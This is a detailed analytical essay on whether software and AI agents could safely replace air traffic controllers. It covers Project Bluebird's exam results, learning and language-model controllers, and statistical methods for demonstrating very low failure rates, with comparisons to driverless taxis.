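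In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people about the traffic risks they would accept. To be equally acceptable, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers. Passengers might want a similar margin from an automated air traffic controller, or a larger one because they can't choose who directs their flight, but nobody has shown that they would.

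People sometimes blame the human more than the machine. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) described crashes in which a driver and an automated car shared control and both made mistakes. Participants blamed the driver more. If the same is true of air traffic control, a controller who approved an automated system's bad suggestion would get most of the blame.

These attitudes are a poor guide to how safe a machine is, but they affect how long it would stay in use. If accidents occurred at EUROCONTROL's ceiling rate, Europe would have a 73 per cent chance of at least one accident involving air traffic management in five years. With software four times safer, the chance would still be 28 per cent. If the public then forced a return to human control, passengers would lose the safer system because of an accident that was consistent with the original estimates.

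## Whether a machine can do a controller's work

Project Bluebird has tested software on an examination that NATS sets for its own trainees. Carvell and colleagues ran the tests in January and August 2025, using the five-month basic course that every new trainee takes. Trainees who pass go on to advanced training rather than controlling live traffic, so a program that passed would have met the standard NATS expects of a beginner.

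The Bluebird tests are still harder than those given to most such software. Researchers often simplify the job to suit their method, for example by putting every aircraft at the same level and letting the program change only their speeds. NATS training specialists wrote the Bluebird exercises, and instructors judged the results.

### The examination

The programs, which the researchers call agents, ran in BluebirdDT, Project Bluebird's simulator. It reproduces Medway, a fictional sector that the training college uses. Developers could run about 30 practice exercises as often as they liked, but the examination exercises were hidden from them, as they are from students.

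Each agent controlled three 30-minute simulations while an instructor watched. The instructor wrote a report on each run and graded each area of competence as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor then read the three reports together and rated each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark, but students are expected to fully achieve most areas and must be rated satisfactory in all of them.

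To find out whether instructors agreed with one another, the researchers replayed 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors score each one. They measured agreement with Spearman's rho, which is 1 if two people rank the runs in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The average was 0.59. Agreement was much lower when the researchers shuffled the scores at random, so the instructors were responding to real differences between the runs. But 0.59 is only moderate agreement, and another instructor might have graded a particular run differently. Instructors were about as consistent in scoring agents as in scoring trainees.

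### How closely the simulator matches real flying

The examination is fair only if aircraft in BluebirdDT behave like those in the college's own simulator. To test this, the researchers replayed trainees' instructions from the college in BluebirdDT and compared the flight paths. In the three examination exercises, average errors were 0.17 to 0.26 nautical miles horizontally and 10 to 37 feet vertically. Instructors had suggested limits of 2.5 miles and 500 feet, because smaller errors would probably not change the conflicts in an exercise. In the worst exercise, 8 per cent of aircraft exceeded a limit, and the researchers checked those by hand.

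Real aircraft are harder to imitate. BluebirdDT can also simulate the sectors that the London control centre handles, using a model trained on past flights. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's predictions on a week of real traffic. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the predicted rate of descent was wrong by 566 feet a minute on average, compared with 1,009 for BADA, the standard model. That is a big improvement, but an error of that size lasting two minutes would still exceed the 1,000-foot separation minimum. Any program that controls real aircraft has to leave room for such errors.

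BluebirdDT also lacks some ordinary instructions. It cannot yet represent holding patterns, and it treats "speed 220 knots or greater" as "speed 220 knots". Keane and colleagues have set out the evidence needed to show that the simulator is accurate enough for training and testing agents, but don't yet claim to have shown it.

### How Hawk and Falcon choose instructions

Carvell and colleagues examined two agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts, studying training materials and discussing practice runs with instructors. A decision tree selects which rules to apply. Hawk uses one set of rules to keep aircraft apart and another to find ways to shorten routes and reduce the time aircraft spend below their cruising levels. For example, if two aircraft need to swap levels, Hawk can turn both so that they are far enough apart for one to climb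 while the other descends.

Falcon searches for a plan that describes each aircraft's path as a series of waypoints with a level at each. It improves the paths using CMA-ES, an optimisation method loosely modelled on evolution. CMA-ES makes a batch of random changes to a plan, scores the results and centres the next batch on the best ones. It also learns which changes work well together, such as moving two neighbouring waypoints in the same direction. Falcon's developers restricted the search to plans in which each aircraft meets the agreed conditions for leaving the sector.

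The table gives the assessor's ratings, with "pass" for satisfactory and "fail" for unsatisfactory:

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Coordination means handing aircraft to the next sector as agreed. In January, Hawk failed three times to get aircraft to their exit levels. Its developers then gave those levels higher priority and changed the rules so Hawk would spot conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner. In August, every aircraft reached its exit level.

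Hawk went from failing everything to passing three of the four areas in seven months. But some of that improvement may not carry over to other traffic. Hawk probably faced the same examination exercises twice, since the researchers describe only three, and its developers had the January comments to work from.

### Why Hawk failed on safety

Hawk never lost separation in August, but the assessor noted one unsafe clearance, which Hawk made safe only by adding headings afterwards. The assessor also noted six failures to ensure separation, where the aircraft would have stayed apart only if Hawk sent further instructions in time. Falcon had the same weakness in January. It never lost separation, but in several situations it did not ensure safety.

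Six failures in 90 minutes is four an hour. Suppose, purely for illustration, that after one in 10,000 of these failures the next instruction doesn't get through and the aircraft come too close. That would cause a loss of separation about every 2,500 hours, or every three and a half months in a sector that is always open, so a 90-minute examination would almost never reveal the danger.

The assessor was right to fail Hawk, even though it kept every aircraft apart. A defender of Hawk could argue that this standard was written for people, since a controller may be distracted and forget to send the second instruction, while a program can check every aircraft each time the radar updates. That is a fair reason to allow a machine slightly smaller margins against forgetting, but it still needs margins in case the radio fails, another call blocks the transmission, the pilot is slow to respond or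 the program itself stops working.

The researchers held Hawk to the standard that trainees must meet, but didn't report how trainees scored on the same three exercises. If many trainees also fail several times to ensure separation, Hawk may be closer to an average beginner than its rating suggests.

### What the agents did not have to do

The agents were examined in four of the course's six areas of competence. Carvell and colleagues left out communication and human factors, which includes a student's resilience after a mistake. The agents sent instructions as text in a fixed format, so they never had to understand a pilot, check a readback or wait for a busy frequency to clear.

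The agents also did only part of the coordination. The researchers fixed the terms of each handover in advance, so an agent had to meet them but did not have to negotiate with the next sector. In real traffic, a controller may ask a neighbouring sector to accept an aircraft at a different level, which can be the simplest way to resolve a conflict.

The examination also left out tasks such as telling pilots about nearby traffic, confirming the identity of arriving aircraft and managing aircraft leaving controlled airspace. BluebirdDT gave every aircraft a working transponder, even where the original exercise included an aircraft without one. The researchers could also turn off the wind for an agent that couldn't allow for it.

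These omissions take out much of the teamwork that Pritchett considers central to the job. Some are easy to justify, since speech recognition would have been a distraction in a first test of how well a program separates aircraft. The simulator covers only en route traffic in detail, and researchers still have to set up radio failures and cabin decompressions by hand. We can therefore learn little about emergencies from Hawk's results, and nothing about tower control.

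Pepper and colleagues write that agents are already nearing the performance of human controllers in routine scenarios. Hawk's results support the weaker claim that a program nearly passed a beginner's examination with spoken communication removed.

Project Bluebird's partners plan to go beyond the training sector. Aerospace America describes an experiment planned for 2026 in which an agent would receive live information about real aircraft. In this form of shadow operation, the agent's decisions would not affect the traffic. The experiment would expose the agent to real weather and untidy data. It would show less about what happens after the agent and the controller disagree, because the real aircraft would follow the controller and the researchers would have to simulate the outcome of the agent's decisions.

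### Testing each instruction before sending it

Another Bluebird agent, Mallard, addresses the fault for which Hawk failed. In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), its developers explain that rule-based agents tend to assume a standard manoeuvre will be safe in a familiar situation. A turn that resolves one conflict may create another further along the route. Mallard is designed to simulate every plan before it sends any instruction:

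1. It draws up the most efficient route for each aircraft in the sector or due to enter within 15 minutes.
2. It simulates up to an hour of traffic, with variations in the wind and in how fast pilots respond.
3. It also simulates 15 minutes in which the aircraft receive no further instructions.
4. If two aircraft come too close in any of these simulations, it tries a standard solution, such as moving both into different lanes, and simulates the whole sector again.
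5. If that creates a new conflict, it works on the new one or goes back and tries something else.
6. It starts sending instructions only when it has a plan that passes every test.

The third step is a direct check for ensured separation. Searching through plans would take too long if aircraft could turn in any direction, so Mallard assumes an airspace with fixed satellite-guided routes. Each route has a lane 3.5 miles to either side, which keeps aircraft in opposite lanes 7 miles apart. Mallard then chooses only lanes, levels and speeds.

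This design is promising, but so far its developers have only discussed its behaviour with controllers and tested it in simplified scenarios. It would also need airspace that many sectors don't have. Mallard predicts traffic with BluebirdDT, the same simulator its developers use to test it. If BluebirdDT makes descending aircraft too predictable, Mallard's margins will be too small and the test won't reveal the mistake. Testing Mallard on a different simulator would help to find it.

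### Programs that learn from practice

Hawk and Mallard follow rules that people wrote. A reinforcement learning program instead tries actions in a simulator millions of times and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained this way in BluebirdDT to guide two aircraft along their routes while keeping them at least 5 miles apart. The aircraft flew at the same level, and the program could only turn them.

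The score included a penalty for danger. For two aircraft *d* miles apart, with *d* below 150, that the program predicts will pass *s* miles apart, the penalty is (1 − *d*/150) × e^(−(*s*/5)²). For aircraft 30 miles apart, it is 0.80 if they are heading for a collision, 0.29 if they will pass 5 miles apart and 0.015 if they will pass 10 miles apart. The program also lost points for straying from the route and for sending instructions too often, and it tried to maximize its total score. Because this penalty discourages small gaps but doesn't forbid them, the program may accept a little more danger to keep an aircraft on its route.

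During training, the program could turn an aircraft only 10 degrees at a time. In use, a second program combined repeated turns into one instruction, such as "turn right 70 degrees". In 100 half-hour test runs, the aircraft lost separation once. A version that was allowed from the start to choose any turn up to 90 degrees lost separation in nine of 100 runs.

One failure in 100 runs is too few to give a precise failure rate. The test also involved only two aircraft in an otherwise empty sector, while a controller may handle a dozen or more. The better version sent the two aircraft an average of 81 instructions per run, or one every 22 seconds. No controller could give that many instructions per aircraft by voice in a full sector. When the program only had to follow routes and could ignore collisions, it needed about seven instructions, so the difficulty clearly lay in avoiding other traffic.

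Other learning programs have handled more aircraft but made simpler choices. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) reports almost no near-collisions among simulated air taxis and similar aircraft, but leaves changes of heading and altitude to future work. A near-collision is much worse than a loss of separation, so a program can avoid nearly all near-collisions and still break the separation minimum. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) found that simulated drones still collided occasionally. The suspected cause is that one drone's manoeuvre confuses or delays another in dense traffic.

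Learned systems are also hard to correct. An engineer can trace one of Hawk's bad clearances to a rule and change that rule, as the developers did between January and August. A reinforcement-learning program stores what it learns as thousands or millions of numbers. Its developers can retrain it with a larger penalty for the error, but that may change its behaviour in situations it used to handle well.

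### Language models as controllers

General-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots, could in principle handle both the decisions and the conversation. In *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning* (2024), Justas Andriuškevičius and Junzi Sun tested the decisions by giving language models access to a simulator's traffic data and letting them send instructions. The best version resolved all but one of 120 conflicts, some involving four aircraft. That is impressive for a model not designed to control aircraft, but at that rate it would fail about once every 60 hours in a sector with two conflicts an hour, which is far too often for real traffic.

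Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, tested language models on the conversational part of a controller's work. They transcribed 36 radio exchanges between controllers and the pilot of a light aircraft touring San Francisco Bay. Nine models then replied in the controllers' place, while the pilot's words stayed the same. The researchers varied the models' instructions and produced 540 complete conversations. They compared the models' replies with the real controllers' replies and had another model grade them. A human expert checked a sample of the grades.

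The models' replies reliably sounded like a controller's, but their content was often wrong. At one point the real controller ended radar service and told the pilot to keep the same transponder code and contact Hayward on a new frequency. A model that had been answering with simple acknowledgements output only "Roger", which would have left the pilot without the next frequency.

Mistakes like this built up because each model's input included its own earlier replies. Performance recovered when the researchers replaced those replies with what the controllers had said, but a real conversation can't be corrected that way. Longer and stricter instructions generally worsened performance, although giving the models a complete conversation from another flight helped.

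The study provides little evidence about separation, because the flight and the pilot's words were fixed and the models had no traffic to keep apart. A reply can also differ from the real controller's and still be safe. Six of the nine models were fairly small and can run on people's own computers, and more capable models have come out since. The newest models might do much better, but they would still have to get the content right in every exchange.

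### Understanding speech

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, the number of words a program gets wrong, misses or adds, divided by the number spoken. Jan van Doorn and colleagues adapted OpenAI's Whisper model to air traffic control in *Whisper-ATC* (2024). The adapted model's word error rate was about 1.2 per cent on clean recordings of controllers in a simulator, but 13.5 per cent on real radio calls. The difference comes largely from noise, accents and poor reception.

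The instruction "Descend flight level three three zero" has six words. If each word had a 13.5 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the program would get the whole instruction right only 42 per cent of the time. At 1.2 per cent, it would do so 93 per cent of the time. Errors tend to cluster in the worst recordings, so the actual share of fully correct instructions would be higher. Many errors are also harmless, such as a missed "good morning". But transcribing the second "three" as "one" would change the level by 2,000 feet, even though it counts as only one wrong word.

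An automated controller would have an exact record of its own instructions, so it would only have to check whether the pilot's readback matched. It could also consider only the call signs of aircraft on the radar. If its confidence in a transcription was low, it could ask the pilot to repeat the message, as human controllers do. But we can't tell from word error rates on routine traffic how well it would interpret a frightened pilot describing an unusual problem.

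### What fast progress in general AI implies

General AI models are improving so quickly that test results can be out of date within months. METR, a research organisation, tracks this progress with time horizons. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR estimates this at less than four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR's time horizons for 80 per cent success are shorter.

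These figures are strong evidence that models can do longer and more complicated work than before, but much weaker evidence about whether they can do a job in which failures must be very rare. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would, if it failed at a constant rate, fail about once every 23 hours. European controllers and the systems around them have one serious loss of separation about every 66,000 flight hours, or every 6,600 hours in a sector with ten aircraft, so the model would fail nearly 300 times as often.

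That comparison is very rough, since most failed software tasks wouldn't endanger anyone. It also doesn't show that the gap is permanent. If the model's failure rate halved every four months, a 300-fold gap would close in less than three years. But nobody has shown that rare failures decline as fast as common ones. A model may complete more tasks because it has learned to avoid ordinary mistakes, while still making unusual ones.

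METR's tasks are also mostly in software, where a model can often run its program, see an error and try again before anyone depends on the result. Because aircraft keep moving, a controller has limited time to correct a bad clearance.

General models may be useful for building automated controllers sooner than for doing the controlling themselves. Project Bluebird already uses language models to write traffic scenarios for testing its agents. A model could also suggest changes to Hawk's rules after each failed exercise. Engineers could read and test those changes before the program sent any instructions, which they can't do with a decision a language model makes on the spot.

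## Whether a very low failure rate can be shown before use

Hawk controlled simulated traffic for 90 minutes in August 2025 without a loss of separation. Even a program that loses separation twice an hour on average has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 90 minutes without one. Engineers need longer tests to rule out lower failure rates, and extremely long ones at the rates regulators set as targets.

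### What a test without failures proves

Suppose software fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. Its chance of running for T hours without failing is e^(−λT), which falls as λ rises. If it does run that long without failing, engineers can reject any rate that would have made this result very unlikely, usually meaning a chance below 5 per cent. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, or about 3, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/T. For Hawk's 1.5 hours, that is about 2 failures per hour.

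A test could realistically compare software with human controllers on losses of separation. European controllers have a serious loss of separation about once every 6,600 hours in a sector with ten aircraft, so software would have to run for about 20,000 hours without one to show that it is at least as good. Fifty simulated sectors running day and night would reach that total in 17 days.

To show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, software has to run for 3 billion hours without failing, which would take a single copy about 342,000 years.

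Flight hours accumulate faster in real traffic. If the 45,000 flights that the FAA handles each day last two hours on average, they make about 33 million flight hours a year. Showing that the software meets ICAO's target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour would take 600 million flight hours without an accident, or about 18 years. One accident in that time would extend the test to about 29 years. ICAO also counts a collision as two accidents, which would double the 18 years to 36. The software would have to control every flight in the country during that time, so none of this evidence could exist before the software went into use.

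Road deaths are more common than air collisions, but still too rare for this kind of test. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they match American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars did have fatal accidents at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

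Crashes and injuries are common enough that a few million miles of driving would be informative. Losses of separation in air traffic control are also common enough to be useful, but a low rate of these losses doesn't guarantee a low rate of collisions if the software and the conflict alert share a fault.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defends a target as low as 10⁻⁹ as reasonable for critical equipment on airliners, even though nobody can test for it. Over the 30-year life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, that rate still leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one catastrophic failure, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

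### Fixing bugs and writing several versions

In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that cleverer analysis of the results could not remove the need for these long tests. Their example was a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of a million hours, or 114 years, to appear, and that one failure would give only a crude estimate of the rate. They thought fault-tolerant systems were too expensive to test more than about ten copies, and with ten the first failure would take an average of 114,000 years.

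One possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line, but this saves far too little time. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. On the line they fitted to these results, each fix cuts the rate to about a quarter of what it was. If the system in their example handled ten inputs a second, it would need a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the line reaches after 23 fixes. But engineers can't fix a bug until it causes a failure, and even if the line stays straight, the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to cause one.

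Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining bugs are harder to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Another possible shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. The system then fails only if at least two are wrong at once. If each version is wrong once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will be wrong together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Engineers could establish each version's failure rate with about five weeks of testing.

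If a system's program versions do not fail independently, its failure rate could be as high as one in 100 per hour. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Later experiments had similar results.

One reason that separate programs' failures are not independent, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose 1 per cent of traffic situations are hard, and two programs each get a tenth of those wrong but make no other mistakes. Each program then fails once in 1,000 situations, so if their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million. But both are wrong in a hundredth of the hard situations, which is once in 10,000 situations overall.

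Engineers can't rule out joint failures by testing for them either. Butler and Finelli imagine software versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, the rate of joint failures would be about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Suppose the actual rate is 10⁻⁷. A test lasting 100 years would still have a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure, and engineers might then conclude that the system was hundreds of times safer than it is.

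The two programs in Erzberger's design for automated control may both perform poorly on the same traffic, such as a descending aircraft when neither program has data on its weight. Multiplying their failure rates therefore won't give the risk of a collision. The second program is still worth having, since using several versions of a program has been more reliable in experiments than using one.

### Even odds of lasting as long again

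A related calculation gives the chance that software will keep working after a successful test. Suppose an observer initially treats every failure rate λ as equally plausible. After x hours without a failure, the weight on each rate is proportional to e^(−λx), so low rates are more plausible than high ones. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over those weights gives x/(x + t). The chance of running for another x hours without a failure is therefore one half.

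If an observer has no other evidence about a piece of software, 1,000 hours without failure gives it an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about one chance in ten of lasting another year. To have even odds of lasting a billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing. The observer could start from different prior assumptions, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that this wouldn't close a gap of several orders of magnitude between the hours tested and the hours required.

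The observer can reach a stronger conclusion only by starting with a stronger belief that the system is reliable. In one example, engineers want even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but they will test it for only 1,000. Before testing begins, they need to be almost convinced that it will last the million hours.

### Testing faster than real time

These figures assume that an hour of testing takes an hour. Butler and Finelli accept that engineers can test some slow systems much faster. If a system receives only one input a day, and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, years of operation pass in minutes. They worked out the average time to the first failure for a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in ten hours, tested at that speed on one computer:

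| How often the system receives an input | Average time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| Ten times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

Flight-control computers belong in the top row. Software that directs air traffic is much slower, because it may send only one clearance a minute. Suppose the target is 10⁻⁸ dangerous clearances per sector hour, which is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour in a sector with ten aircraft:

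1. At 60 clearances an hour, no more than one clearance in 6 billion may be dangerous.
2. By the 3/T rule, with clearances in place of hours, the software has to give 18 billion clearances without a dangerous one.
3. At a tenth of a second each, one computer would need 57 years.
4. A thousand computers would need three weeks.

This is a good reply to the argument that testing would take too long. A tenth of a second per clearance may be optimistic, since a program such as Mallard simulates up to an hour of traffic before sending anything. If each clearance took 10 seconds to test, a thousand computers would need nearly six years, but ten thousand would need only seven months. Looking back on their earlier work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. They thought the main doubts would then be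 about the test equipment and how the answers are judged.

Realism is the harder of these to establish for air traffic. Suppose a situation arises once in a million sector hours, the software always mishandles it, and the simulator can't produce it. The software would pass the test, but in real traffic it would fail at a rate of at least 10⁻⁶ per hour, a hundred times the target. BluebirdDT has a known gap of this kind because it lacks holding patterns.

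Engineers could look for missing situations by comparing the simulator with recordings of real traffic. But to show that the simulator leaves out fewer than one dangerous situation in 100 million hours, they would need 300 million hours of recordings with no dangerous situation that the simulator lacks. That is 34 years of traffic from 1,000 sectors, and aircraft and procedures would change in that time. Engineers could also add rare events, such as radio failures, by hand, but to turn the results into a failure rate, they would need to know how often each event happens.

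The simulated clearances must also be independent tests. Sixty clearances in one quiet hour involve much the same aircraft and weather, so getting them all right is weaker evidence than getting 60 unrelated ones right. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that ignoring this dependence can make claims of reliability extremely optimistic. In the most extreme case they consider, every test repeats the result of the first, so a thousand successes are no stronger evidence than one.

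Each of the 18 billion clearances must also be judged safe or unsafe. At 15 seconds each, one person working without a break would take about 8,600 years, so a program has to do the judging. It can easily detect that two aircraft have come within 5 miles of each other, and it can check for ensured separation, as Mallard does. It would be harder to write a program that recognises every unsafe clearance an instructor would mark down, especially since the instructors in the Bluebird study agreed with one another only moderately.

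Checking a program's answers during testing also takes computing time. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test system at a British defence laboratory that could run about a million cases per second on each processor core, but only 320 when it also checked the answers.

The judging program will make mistakes. If it misses half of the dangerous clearances at random, the upper bound only doubles. But if it uses the same trajectory predictor as the software under test, it may miss every dangerous clearance caused by a fault in the predictor, however long the test runs. It will also raise false alarms. At one false alarm per million correct clearances, people would have to examine 18,000 false alarms without dismissing a real failure.

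### Evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it, such as who wrote it, how the developers checked it, and how similar programs have performed. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a probability for each possible failure rate, then update the probabilities after the test. But few experts can give a probability for every possible rate, and a small change in their answers may change the result considerably.

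*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires much less from experts. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a version in which an expert makes one statement and the method assumes the worst about everything the statement leaves open. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent sure that a safety system fails on no more than 5 demands in 10,000. In the worst case, the system fails on exactly 5 in 10,000 if the expert is right and on every demand if the expert is wrong. The expected failure rate is then about 105 in 10,000, of which 100 come from the 1 per cent chance that the expert is wrong.

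A short test removes most of that doubt, because a system that always fails would fail on the first demand. After 50 successful demands, the worst-case figure drops to 5.7 in 10,000. But it can never drop below 5 in 10,000, because the expert never claimed a lower failure rate.

The same reasoning could greatly shorten a test of automated control. Suppose experts are 99 per cent sure that the software makes a dangerous mistake no more than once in a billion hours. If it then runs for about 410,000 hours without one, the worst-case expected rate falls to 10⁻⁸ per hour. Running it in fifty sectors at once, the test could be finished in a little over 11 months. Without the experts' opinion, it would take 300 million hours with no dangerous mistake to bring the 95 per cent upper bound down to the same figure. Only a small part of this difference comes from comparing an expected rate with an upper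 bound.

The conclusion depends mostly on the experts' initial confidence, so they need a very good reason for it. They might point to the developers' record. If a method has produced n systems that all met their target, and nobody knows anything else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next system will meet its target at (n + 1)/(n + 2). To be 99 per cent sure, the experts would need 98 earlier successes, and they would have to know that each of those systems fails less than once in a billion hours.

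Littlewood and Wright (1995) studied the problem in more detail in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, allowing for differences between similar products. They found that even an excellent record with earlier products raises confidence in a new one only modestly. A company may have millions of hours of experience with two or three products, but it needs experience with many to learn how much they vary.

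Another source of confidence is mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires, but a proof can contain errors, and the specification may describe the world wrongly. It is even harder to derive a failure rate from the use of good engineering practice. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that engineers still could not agree on how much reliability to infer when a system's developers had followed the practices in IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard.

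Experts disagreed in this way over the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The original requirement was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure. A review found that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because the station also had a simpler backup system that didn't use software. Regulators accepted this figure, and extensive testing later supported it. An air traffic provider could also accept a higher failure rate from its software if it had a strong independent backup, but it would need evidence about the backup as well.

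### Software simple enough to be perfect

Engineers may find it easier to argue that a very simple program has no faults than that it fails at most once in a billion hours. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, call software perfect if it will never fail in a particular environment, however long it runs there. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, so they estimate the probability that it is.

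A claim that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail, covers the program's whole life. To have a 99 per cent chance of handling 100 demands without a failure, a program needs a failure rate of no more than about one in 10,000 demands. For 10,000 demands, it needs a rate of no more than about one in a million. If engineers are 99 per cent sure that the program is perfect, they can be at least 99 per cent sure that it will handle any number of demands without a failure.

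A simple program that is probably perfect can also make a complicated one safer. Suppose a complicated program plans the traffic and gives a dangerous clearance once in 10,000 hours, and a simple program blocks any clearance that would break a fixed rule. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the blocker is imperfect, the expected rate of dangerous clearances that it fails to block is at most 10⁻⁴ × 0.01, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. The calculation assumes that an imperfect blocker misses every dangerous clearance, so engineers don't have to assume that the two programs fail independently, but they do have to assume that, given the two probabilities, the planner is no more likely to fail if the blocker has a fault.

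The 10⁻⁶ is an average of two possibilities. There is a 99 per cent chance that the blocker stops every dangerous clearance and a 1 per cent chance that it stops none. If every control centre uses the same blocker and it is imperfect, all of them will be exposed at once.

The method depends on the program being simple. Littlewood and Strigini contrast nuclear protection systems, which may need only a few lines of code, with air traffic control systems, which are massive, distributed and interactive. A claim of perfection would not be credible for a program that plans a whole sector's traffic, but it might be for one that stops a controller from clearing anyone onto a runway in front of a landing jet, a check that would have caught the mistake at LaGuardia.

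Engineers can sometimes test such a small program on every possible input. Ashmore estimated that a 32-core computer could do this within a day for software that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no settings, which have about 134 million combinations. A sector has far too many combinations to test this way. If each of 12 aircraft could be in only 1,000 states, there would be 10³⁶ combinations. Even exhaustive testing can't protect a program from missing data, such as the fire truck that LaGuardia's surveillance system didn't show.

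### When the software changes

All of this evidence is about one version of the software. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, asked how many more tests engineers should run after a failure and a fix. Their example came from a nuclear protection system. Engineers had to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that it failed on no more than one demand in 1,000, and about 4,600 test demands without a failure would be enough.

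If the system failed on the 1,000th demand, restarting the same test would be too lenient, because engineers would be ignoring that failure, and even a poor system will eventually pass if they keep retesting it. Littlewood and Wright would require another 5,635 demands without a failure. If the first failure came on the last demand of the original test, they would require only 2,033 more, because the long run of successes before it is still evidence of reliability.

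That credit depends on the fix not creating a worse fault somewhere else. Engineers have some reason to assume this after changing one rule in a program like Hawk, but much less after retraining a learned system. Unless they can show which decisions have stayed the same, they should treat the retrained version as a new system.

Frequent updates would then limit what anyone could learn from experience. Suppose a learned system controls 50 sectors day and night, and its developers retrain it every six months. Each version runs for about 219,000 sector hours, so even without a single failure, the upper bound on its failure rate never falls below 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That would show that each version has at most about a tenth of the rate of serious losses of separation that European controllers have now. But even after 30 years of service, the bound would still be more than a thousand times higher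 than a target of 10⁻⁸.

In simulation, engineers can rerun all 18 billion clearances on every new version. They can also give the old and new versions the same recorded traffic and examine each clearance where the two differ. If they differ on one clearance in 10,000, a million recorded clearances will produce 100 differences, few enough for instructors to study individually. These tests would catch many harmful changes, but would miss any that affect only situations missing from both the recordings and the simulator.

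## What other safety-critical jobs show

Machines already make decisions, or come close to it, in several other jobs where a mistake can kill someone. Unlike automated air traffic control, driverless taxis, driverless metros, collision-avoidance equipment in airliners and AI in breast screening all have records from real use.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. The software does all the driving, though it can request help from a remote employee with an unusual scene. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

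The newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers covers the first 56.7 million of those miles, up to January 2025. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, built a human benchmark from police crash records and traffic counts for the same places and types of road. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. At junctions, they had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles, with a confidence interval from 87 to 99 per cent. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers. The researchers work for Waymo, but they used crash reports that companies must file with the federal regulator, so outsiders can check the counts.

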